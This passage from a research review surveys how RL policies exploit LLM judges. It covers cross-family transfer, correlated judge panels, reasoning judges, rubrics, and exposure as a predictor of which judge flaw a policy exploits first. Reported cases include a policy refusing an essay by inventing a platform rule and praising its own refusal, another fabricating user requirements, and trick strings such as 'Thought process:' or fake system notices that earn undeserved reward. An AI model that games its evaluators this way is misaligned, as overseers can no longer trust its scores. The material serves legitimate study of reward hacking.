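Both outside judges accepted many wrong answers before any training, and Gemma accepted more than the policy's own judge did. A judge can therefore miss these errors even if it comes from a different model family than the policy. Self-play against the Qwen judge raised every other judge's acceptance of wrong answers. Zhou counted 255 cases in which the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges unanimously accepted a wrong answer only after self-play. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted before.

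How much kinship seems to matter depends on the measure. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the policy's own judge, smaller for the larger Qwen models, and smallest for Gemma and Llama. As a share of headroom, Gemma's rise is larger than those of both larger Qwen judges. The table covers only two outside families, which differ by 48 points on that measure, so it is weak evidence of what a typical outside judge would do.

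Llama was best at resisting the policy's wrong answers, but it also began to reject more of the right ones. Zhou's figures imply that its acceptance of right answers fell from 75% to 65%, while every other judge still accepted at least 93%. The gap between Llama's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 27 points to 8. The policy's own judge ended with a gap of 6 points. Qwen3-14B, which is from the policy's family, was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones after self-play, with a gap of 17 points.

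The errors also transferred in the other direction. Before training, Qwen3-4B accepted 35% of Gemma's wrong answers. It accepted 62% and 64% after two runs in which Gemma's verdicts had inflated, but 31% after a third run in which they had not. The wrong answers therefore became more convincing to Qwen only when the policy had learned to exploit its own judge, not through training alone.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found much weaker transfer. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with GRPO against frozen judges, then had Llama-3.2-3B re-score the wrong answers that had fooled those judges. Answers that fooled a 1.5B Qwen judge used 5% of Llama's headroom for one policy and −18% for the other. The negative figure means that Llama accepted those answers less often than it had accepted the untrained policy's errors. For the 3B and 7B Qwen judges, the figures ranged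 from 7% to 36%.

A weak judge may have many flaws that other judges don't share, while an error that fools a strong judge may fool most other judges too. Wang checked whether weaker judges were more tolerant of arithmetic slips, but slips were about equally common in the answers that fooled weak and strong judges.

### Using an unrelated judge as the reward

A judge from another model family may reject errors that the policy learned while training against a different judge, but still have blind spots. Those blind spots matter once the new judge's verdicts are used as the reward.

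When Zhou trained the Qwen policy against a Llama judge, the judge–truth gap reached 40 points. On the same 128 questions, it reached 61 points when the policy judged itself. Most of this 21-point difference probably existed before training. If the two judges' initial acceptance rates on the full test set also hold for these questions, the gap started at about 26 points with Llama and 44 with Qwen. Training would then have added about 14 points with Llama and 17 with Qwen.

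Wang's experiments allow a closer comparison because judges from different families began with almost equal AUC. AUC, also called AUROC, is the chance that a judge scores a right answer higher than a wrong one. Wang set each judge's passing score so that it accepted 80% of right answers before training. The table shows the results for a Qwen2.5 policy with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before | After 101–150 steps | Share of headroom used |
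|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 83% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 67% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 85% |

At both levels of skill, the related Qwen judge falls between the Llama judge and the OLMo judge. The most resistant judge in the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, was also related to the policy. It had an AUC of 0.89 and lost 37% of its headroom. Outside judges did not prevent the policy's accuracy on new problems from falling either. It dropped from 33% to 2% with the smaller OLMo judge and to 21% with the larger one, compared with 9% and 25% for the two Qwen judges in the table.

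This comes close to the test that the argument from shared errors needs, in which judges are equally accurate but differ in how closely they are related to the policy. However, a judge that shares the policy's errors will grade the policy's answers less accurately from the start, which lowers its AUC. Comparing judges with equal AUC excludes this effect, so the table shows only whether a closely related judge is easier to exploit during training. The judges were small and gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, and each pairing had only two to four runs.

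Results also varied among judges from other model families in Rentschler and Roberts' experiments. They reported that accuracy declined with two frozen judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, but not with Llama or Mistral in the same set of runs.

### Panels that must agree

Several judges together might reject an answer that one of them would wrongly accept. Zhou combined the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges into a panel that accepts an answer only if all three do. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before self-play and 55% after, barely less than Llama alone. This was the mildest of three runs, which averaged 65% after self-play. Under this strict rule, the panel also rejected about 36% of the right answers after self-play.

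Shared errors explain only part of this failure. If the three judges erred independently, the panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers would be the product of their individual rates, or 24% before self-play and 47% after. The actual rate was 20 points higher before self-play and 8 points higher after, when the panel accepted 581 wrong answers rather than about 497. By then the panel was weak mainly because two of its judges each accepted over 90% of the wrong answers, so Llama did nearly all the rejecting.

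In code, the errors overlapped more. Zhou had three judges grade programs that Qwen3-1.7B had written without any training against a judge. All three judges accepted the same 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 45% of its own wrong programs. Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, accepted only 26%, while Gemma, from another family, accepted 60%.

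Using the panel's verdict as the reward made the policy's errors more convincing. On the 128-question subset, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%. When the policy was trained against the single Qwen judge, Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of wrong answers on the full test set. For a wrong answer to earn the panel's reward, it had to fool all three judges, and such errors were apparently also more likely to fool a new judge. But Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the panel's members, so the result does not show how well a judge from a fourth family would have caught the errors.

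Zhou explains these failures with a model in which all judges respond to one signal, the plausibility of the answer. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is the panel, as long as an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. A plausible enough answer will then pass any such panel. But real judges do not all respond to one signal. In Wang's experiment, some of the answers that fooled a Qwen judge were less convincing to Llama than ordinary errors were.

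### What averaging removes and what it keeps

A panel can also average its members' scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze how much error remains. If J judges have errors of variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the panel's error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,\big[1+(J-1)\,\rho\big]$$

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, averaging ten judges' scores cuts the error variance to a tenth, because one judge's overrating tends to cancel another's underrating. Overrating that all the judges share doesn't cancel. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average levels off at ρσ² as the number of judges, J, grows. The panel is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges, which cannot exceed 1/ρ.

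Measured panels of judges are much less informative than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number to 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would be expected to fail together on less than one item in the entire test.

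*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges provide as much information as 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Family mattered on one dataset, UltraFeedback, but ten judges there still provided only as much information as 3.36 independent ones. Asking one model repeatedly is worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the votes of Qwen3 juries had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so any number of votes provides little more information than one. Mixing families under the same prompt did not by itself make the errors independent.

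A correlated panel also protects less against search than an independent one. Afrin and Shihab show that when a system picks the best-scoring of K answers, the expected overstatement of quality is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the panel's error times √(log K), apart from any fixed offset for the prompt. By this bound, choosing among about 420 answers with the nine-judge panel is as risky as choosing among 16 with a single judge. If the nine judges were independent, the panel could choose among about 69 billion answers at the same risk.

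Agreement among the judges also does not show that their common error is small. If five judges all give an essay 9 out of 10, the essay could deserve a 9, or it could deserve a 5 and all five judges could be overrating it by four points. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores cannot distinguish these cases without outside evidence or further assumptions.

#### Separate pretraining

An earlier experiment at Google varied how closely related the judges were while holding almost everything else fixed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times, again with different seeds, to produce 25 reward models for each size and task. These reward models had nearly equal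 accuracy on ordinary test data.

One reward model picked the best of several answers, and other reward models scored its choice. Those that shared its pretraining rated the choice higher than those that did not. Two judges with the same pretraining are therefore more likely to make the same error, even if they are equally skilled. This supports the argument from shared origins, although the experiment varied whether the judges shared pretraining with each other, not whether they shared it with the policy.

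Panels of separately pretrained reward models also worked better than panels whose models shared their pretraining. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model served as the gold judge. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five separately pretrained ones raised it to 90%. During reinforcement learning, the gold score fell least often with panels of separately pretrained models.

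Some habits still earned undeserved high scores from every reward model in the ensemble. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote about half their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, while policies trained to write factually accurate summaries made them shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, attribute this to answers far from the training examples, and say that all the reward models in the ensemble make the same mistake on them. The gold judge was trained on the same examples, and a PaLM 2 model that was not trained on them found more reward hacking.

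#### The limit of a large panel

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes such a panel, assuming that its n reward models are random draws from one population, such as repeated training runs, and that the policy reaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective against their average score. The paper proves that as n increases, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on the population's average score, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. That policy is the one the true reward would have produced if the individual errors average out to zero, but if the population shares a bias, adding reward models brings the policy closer to the result that the bias favors.

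In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, suppose that judges' scores vary randomly around 0.9 for correct answers and 1 for convincing errors. Averaging over a very large panel removes this noise but not the bias the judges share, so the policy still produces 83% convincing errors at β = 0.02, as it did with a single judge. Suppose instead that the judges have different blind spots, so that each convincing error fools only one judge in five and the others accept it 10% of the time. Its average score then falls from 1 to 0.28, and the policy gains nothing by producing it.

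The theorem guarantees little for small panels when the KL penalty's weight, β, is small, because the constant in its error bound can grow exponentially as β shrinks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test panels in their experiments.

### Outside judges on ordinary answers

Judges from another model family look best on answers that no policy has optimized against a judge. Lu and colleagues compared judges by *verifier gain*, the generation–verification gap when the judge discards the answers it rejects. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, the gain was largest when the judge came from another family, smaller when it came from the same family, and minimal when a model judged itself.

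Training for reasoning widened the difference. It made Qwen models accept more of their own wrong answers, but made them better judges of other families' answers.

Factors other than shared blind spots could also explain this. Qwen3 models already check their work in 96% of solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to catch. When the strongest models judge other families, they are also mostly judging weaker solvers, whose answers leave more room for improvement and may contain more obvious mistakes. On the other hand, Lu and colleagues count the DeepSeek models as a separate family, although these are Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek's output. This may hide some of the benefit of an unrelated judge.

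The evidence therefore fits the shared-origin prediction better when a judge only filters ordinary answers, and the persuasion prediction better when the policy trains against the judge. In training, unrelated judges were about as easy to exploit as related ones of equal skill, and judges from one family often accepted errors the policy had learned against another, though to very different degrees. A developer who uses a judge from another family as the reward may start with fewer shared errors, but has little reason to expect the judge's false-positive rate to stay low.

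## Does a stronger judge that reasons resist exploitation?

In Wang's experiment, the most accurate judge was also the hardest to exploit, and Zhou's judges made many of their errors when they had to score an answer before working anything out. Both results suggest using a larger judge, or having the judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Two studies from 2026 trained policies against many such judges, with results that seem to conflict.

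### Larger judges without reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same basic design as Gao and colleagues. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. On a scale from 0 to 9, it scored about 164,000 answers by various models to ordinary requests. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning mainly taught the reasoning judges to stop producing malformed output.

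The judges supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Judges without reasoning were exploited at every size. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while the gold judge's scores fell. With a larger training judge, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and declined later, much as Gao and colleagues had found.

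Two common defenses did not prevent this exploitation. With the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, the researchers tried KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy exploited the judge at every weight. They also had the gold judge write a rubric for each request and gave these rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge, both during its training and while it supplied the reward. The rubrics brought its scores closer to the gold judge's, but the policies still learned to exploit it.

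### Reasoning judges and invented rules

The judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning appeared to prevent exploitation. When policies were trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. The training judges' scores also ended high, so training ended without the usual gap between the two sets of scores.

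The answers were often useless. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge refused, claiming that the platform's rules prohibited writing essays. It made up this rule to fit the request, inserted a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. In its written reasoning, the gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

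The judge's prompt already marked where the candidate answer began and ended, and it included an instruction to give a very low score to any answer crafted to win a high one. Liu and colleagues added instructions aimed at this trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On the 250 creative-writing requests, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On 500 harder requests, which include software engineering and mathematics, it scored only 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did not match its results. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result does not show whether judges from other developers would make the same mistake.

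A second Llama policy trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. It did well on both parts of the benchmark, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests. In one example, a user asked for a short program. The policy wrote one, then made up extra formatting requirements, attributed them to the user and repeated the program in a form that met them. GPT-4.1 marked the rival answer down for not meeting these requirements. The benchmark's instructions required GPT-4.1 to write its own answer first, but it could already see the candidates. Its answer copied the policy's program and followed the invented requirements.

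Other policies also praise themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and excessive length among the recurring ways policies exploit judges that score by rubric.

### Learning the gold judge's reasoning

Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train reasoning judges that never saw the gold judge's reasoning, rewarding them for scores close to the gold judge's. The table compares these judges with the others. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on 738 ordinary answers, multiplied by 100, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 100 means complete agreement.

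| Qwen3 judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 85.1 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| 4B, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | high ratings |
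| 8B, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | high ratings |

Agreement on ordinary answers does not explain which judges led to high ratings. The 14-billion-parameter model with rubrics had the highest agreement, but it was among the judges that the policies visibly exploited. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning produced policies that the gold judge rated highly.

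A likely explanation is that imitation passed on the gold judge's blind spots. A judge that learns from the gold judge's reasoning also learns which arguments the gold judge accepts, such as that a refusal is correct when a rule forbids the request. An answer that exploits this weakness in the small judge then also exploits it in the gold judge. A judge that learned only from scores probably has more flaws that the gold judge doesn't share. When a policy exploits those, the gold score falls, which exposes the problem. Showing the invented-rule refusals to the judges that learned only from scores could test this explanation. If those judges rejected them, the weakness probably came from the gold judge's reasoning.

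The length of the reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained two more 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning from the gold judge, averaging 43 and 200 tokens instead of 982. Policies exploited the 43-token judge more severely than the 200-token one, and policies trained with either judge got lower gold scores than those trained with the 982-token judge. These results aren't evidence that longer reasoning makes answers better, because answers built on invented rules got the highest gold scores.

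In this experiment the policy was a Llama model, the judge was a Qwen model and the gold judge was an OpenAI model, so a shared origin between policy and judge cannot explain the exploit. The relationship between the judge and the gold judge hid the exploit, which made the gold judge a poor check. A stronger model's approval is evidence of quality only if the policy has not learned, directly or through another judge, how to win that approval without doing the task.

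### Rubrics with a stronger judge

Liu and colleagues tested rubrics only with a judge that did not reason. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared two training judges, gpt-oss-120b itself and the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Each judge marked each rubric criterion as met or unmet, and a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained on the weighted total. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

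Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three outside models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. The stronger judge reduced exploitation considerably, although Liu and colleagues' policies had fooled the same model. The rubrics may account for the difference, because a refusal cannot earn many points on a list of facts the answer should contain.

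Even with the stronger judge, training also made answers worse in ways the rubrics missed. When the three outside models used the rubric to compare answers from before and after training, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts. When they compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% went to checking whether claims were true or penalizing unwanted content, so a judge could apply such a rubric perfectly and still reward worse answers. Overall quality on medical questions did fall less with the stronger judge, by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale with gpt-oss-120b compared with 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini.

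Changing the rubric during training helps somewhat. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step so that the policy could not rely on any one of them. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. On science questions, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric and 16.4 points when training ignored about half of the criteria.

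### Better policies from judges that only answer

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. The task was writing short stories. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories on Reddit had received more votes. It gave its verdicts without reasoning and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then learned to predict the gold judge's verdicts, either immediately or after reasoning.

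On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size. Both kinds of judge were then used to train Qwen3 policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers for the judge to compare. In seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judge led to the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. Across all eight settings, the advantage averaged 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. By the end of training, ratings had fallen from their peak by an average of 60 points with answer-only judges and 130 points with reasoning judges.

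Larger judges helped in this study too. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 with an answer-only judge of the same size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
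|---|---|---|
| Task | general requests | short stories |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning | Qwen3-32B trained on Reddit votes, without reasoning |
| How reasoning judges learned | mainly by imitating the gold judge's reasoning | by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone |
| Policy training | GRPO, no KL penalty | online DPO, β = 0.02 |
| Length of training | up to 1,200 steps | about 460 steps |
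| Judge that led to higher gold ratings | with reasoning | without reasoning, in seven of eight settings |

Differences in how the reasoning judges were trained explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on verdicts alone, because their gold judge produced no reasoning to imitate. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges the same way, policies exploited those judges too.

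In both studies, the judges that worked best according to the gold judge generally reached verdicts the way it did. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned, and the best judges had copied its reasoning, whereas Raychev and colleagues' gold judge only answered, as did most of the best judges. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that part of the advantage could come from preferences shared by their answer-only judges and gold judge, since all are Qwen3 models. They had a different model, the much larger Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the stories from answer-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle the question. Stories could also be repetitive despite a high gold rating. With a policy and judge of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories opened with the same line when its gold rating peaked.

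The amount of optimization may explain why Raychev and colleagues' answer-only judges resisted exploitation while Liu and colleagues' did not. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the regularization by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose. Those runs seem to have been in the early part of the curve, where moving further from the starting policy still helps. Liu and colleagues trained for longer and without a KL penalty, which took their policies well past the peak.

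### What accuracy on a fixed test predicts

A fixed test is a good guide to how well a reward model does at best-of-n selection. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test in which a reward model picks the best of four answers. They gave it to 113 reward models and also had each one choose among 16 answers to each problem from seven other benchmarks. Test scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of these choices. In both cases, the reward model judges answers that no policy has learned to tailor to it.

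The test predicted much less about training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with PPO. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored between 50% and 68% led to similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy at all. These were trained from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, while the policy was a Tulu model, built from the same base model with different later training. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend a reward model from the policy's own lineage. This is the opposite of what the shared-errors argument suggests, but it fits Bai and colleagues' suspicion that a judge does better on the kind of answer it trained on.

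Accuracy can also mislead a developer who compares versions of the same judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why accuracy is such a weak guide. They trained four small policies against 13 reward models and used another reward model as the gold judge. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's true improvement was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. An accuracy score counts every error equally, but their theory implies that errors have very different effects on training:

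- Overrating a bad answer usually does little harm if its score is still below the policy's average, because training will make the answer less common anyway.
- An error on an answer that the policy almost never produces has little effect, so exposure matters as well as the judge's error rate.
- Underrating a mediocre answer can even help. If the policy produces mediocre answers much more often than excellent ones, a fair reward can make it settle on them for a long time.

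Shang and colleagues' guarantee about rare answers holds only for a limited amount of training. An answer's starting probability must be below a certain threshold to be safe, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as training continues. An error that does no harm in a short run can therefore dominate a long one, which may be why the invented rules succeeded only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Excluding the kind of harmless errors described in the first point usually made accuracy a better predictor, though still a weak one.

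A judge's accuracy does matter for exploitation. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports less reward hacking with more accurate monitors, although the policy's final performance did not follow this trend with the realistic monitors. A fixed test is useful for rejecting judges that score poorly, but a high score shows only that a judge can rank ordinary answers.

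## Which flaws of the judge does the policy find first?

A developer can also test a judge on answers written to fool it. Such tests usually reveal many flaws, but a training run tends to exploit only one or two of them. Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so besides the judge's flaws, a developer needs to know which bad answers the policy is likely to write.

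### Trivial strings that judges accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on ten responses with no content, such as a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Thought process:". The judges received the question and the correct answer, so they only had to decide whether the response matched. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" for 91% of the questions, and GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 54%. On a harder mathematics set, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space 58% of the time.

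Larger judges were sometimes less safe. Among the Qwen2.5 models, false positives were fairly rare at 7 and 14 billion parameters but became common again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the question themselves and compare the correct answer with their own solution, ignoring the candidate answer. Consistent with this, deleting the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero. Having the judge reason first, with a majority vote over five verdicts, raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's rate from 13% to 88%. Solving the problem first therefore helps only if the judge then compares its solution with the candidate answer. In blind solving, a program makes that comparison.

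Zhao and colleagues began this work after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B. By the end, 94% of the policy's answers were just "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of its answers correct. On four of the five test sets, the same judge accepted "Solution" slightly more often than "Thought Process:", so the judge's flaws do not explain why the policy settled on that phrase.

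Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar mismatch. They trained another Qwen2.5-7B policy with a small judge that reviewed answers a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate, but after about 450 iterations the policy was earning rewards for a lone "{" or for long strings of gibberish. In a separate test, this judge had accepted gibberish only 11% of the time, compared with 35% for answers that asserted their own correctness. Before fine-tuning, the judge had accepted gibberish 21% of the time, yet a policy trained against that version never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the flaw.

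### Exposure and the first exploited pattern

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether exposure predicts what a policy will exploit. They express it as the expected number of rewarded answers per training step:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times f$$

Here N is the number of answers the policy writes per step (256 in these runs), p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. If a pattern appears in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is about 3. A pattern that appears in only 0.5% of answers but is always accepted has an exposure of about 1.3.

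Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. Their policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, the tasks were math problems with whole-number answers, and the judges again saw the correct answer. The policy wrote one of these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers.

The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the trick strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these percentages rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every percentage. Because the percentages did not depend on how often judges accepted a pattern, the researchers could separate the policy's contribution from the judge's.

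They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward. The 36 main runs used seven judges, and three of the runs started from a policy without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The last column of the table shows how well each quantity separated exploited patterns from the rest in the 24 runs with the four main judges.

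| Predictor | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. A developer can still learn a good deal by testing only the judge, since the false-positive rate alone separated most exploited patterns from the others. But it was much less reliable for predicting which dangerous pattern the policy would exploit first. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a worse predictor than chance, with an AUROC of 0.379.

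Exposure also explains Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both versions of that judge. The fine-tuned version accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. They exploited the original in only one, the run in which its highest exposure was large enough.

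In the main runs, "large enough" meant an exposure of at least 1.92. Above that level, the wait in steps was roughly inversely proportional to a pattern's exposure. One newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted "{" on 85% of problems and almost nothing else. The researchers correctly predicted that a policy that rarely wrote "{" would not exploit this flaw.

None of the runs without planted patterns led to exploitation within 300 steps, even with the most vulnerable judge, which shows how artificial the setup was. The original policy's exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every trick string, and extending the fitted relation to that level gives a wait of more than 10,000 steps before exploitation. Yet the 7-billion-parameter policies of Zhao and Huang found such strings much sooner without any planting. They may have written the strings more often from the start, or the relation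 may not hold at low exposure. An experiment with a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy cannot distinguish these explanations. The 12 runs with exploitation also came from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests.

Researchers don't need to plant plausible wrong solutions. In Zhou's GSM8K experiment, about half of the untrained policy's answers were wrong, yet the judge accepted them. Such errors can have far higher exposure than a stray bracket, although Lyu and colleagues did not study them.

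### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues made predictions for ten further runs before training them. In six of these, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose three pairs in which the policy wrote one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Judge | Planted pattern | Share of policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited from |
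|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | step 60 |
| | promise of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | promise of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | step 60 |
| | fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. Exploitation also began within the predicted window each time, though the windows were wide (steps 44 to 153 for the first run in the table). The researchers trained only on pairs with clearly different exposures, and dropped one pair because measurement noise could have reversed its ranking. The test therefore shows that exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first when the difference is large, but not whether it does so when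 the difference is small.

In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern, as a developer's patch might. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of them, and the false-positive rate alone did so in none. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in another, because the policy moved on to a different pattern. In the remaining run, exposure wrongly predicted a fake system notice. The judge accepted this notice 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers overall, so writing the notice was hardly better than answering normally.

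### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

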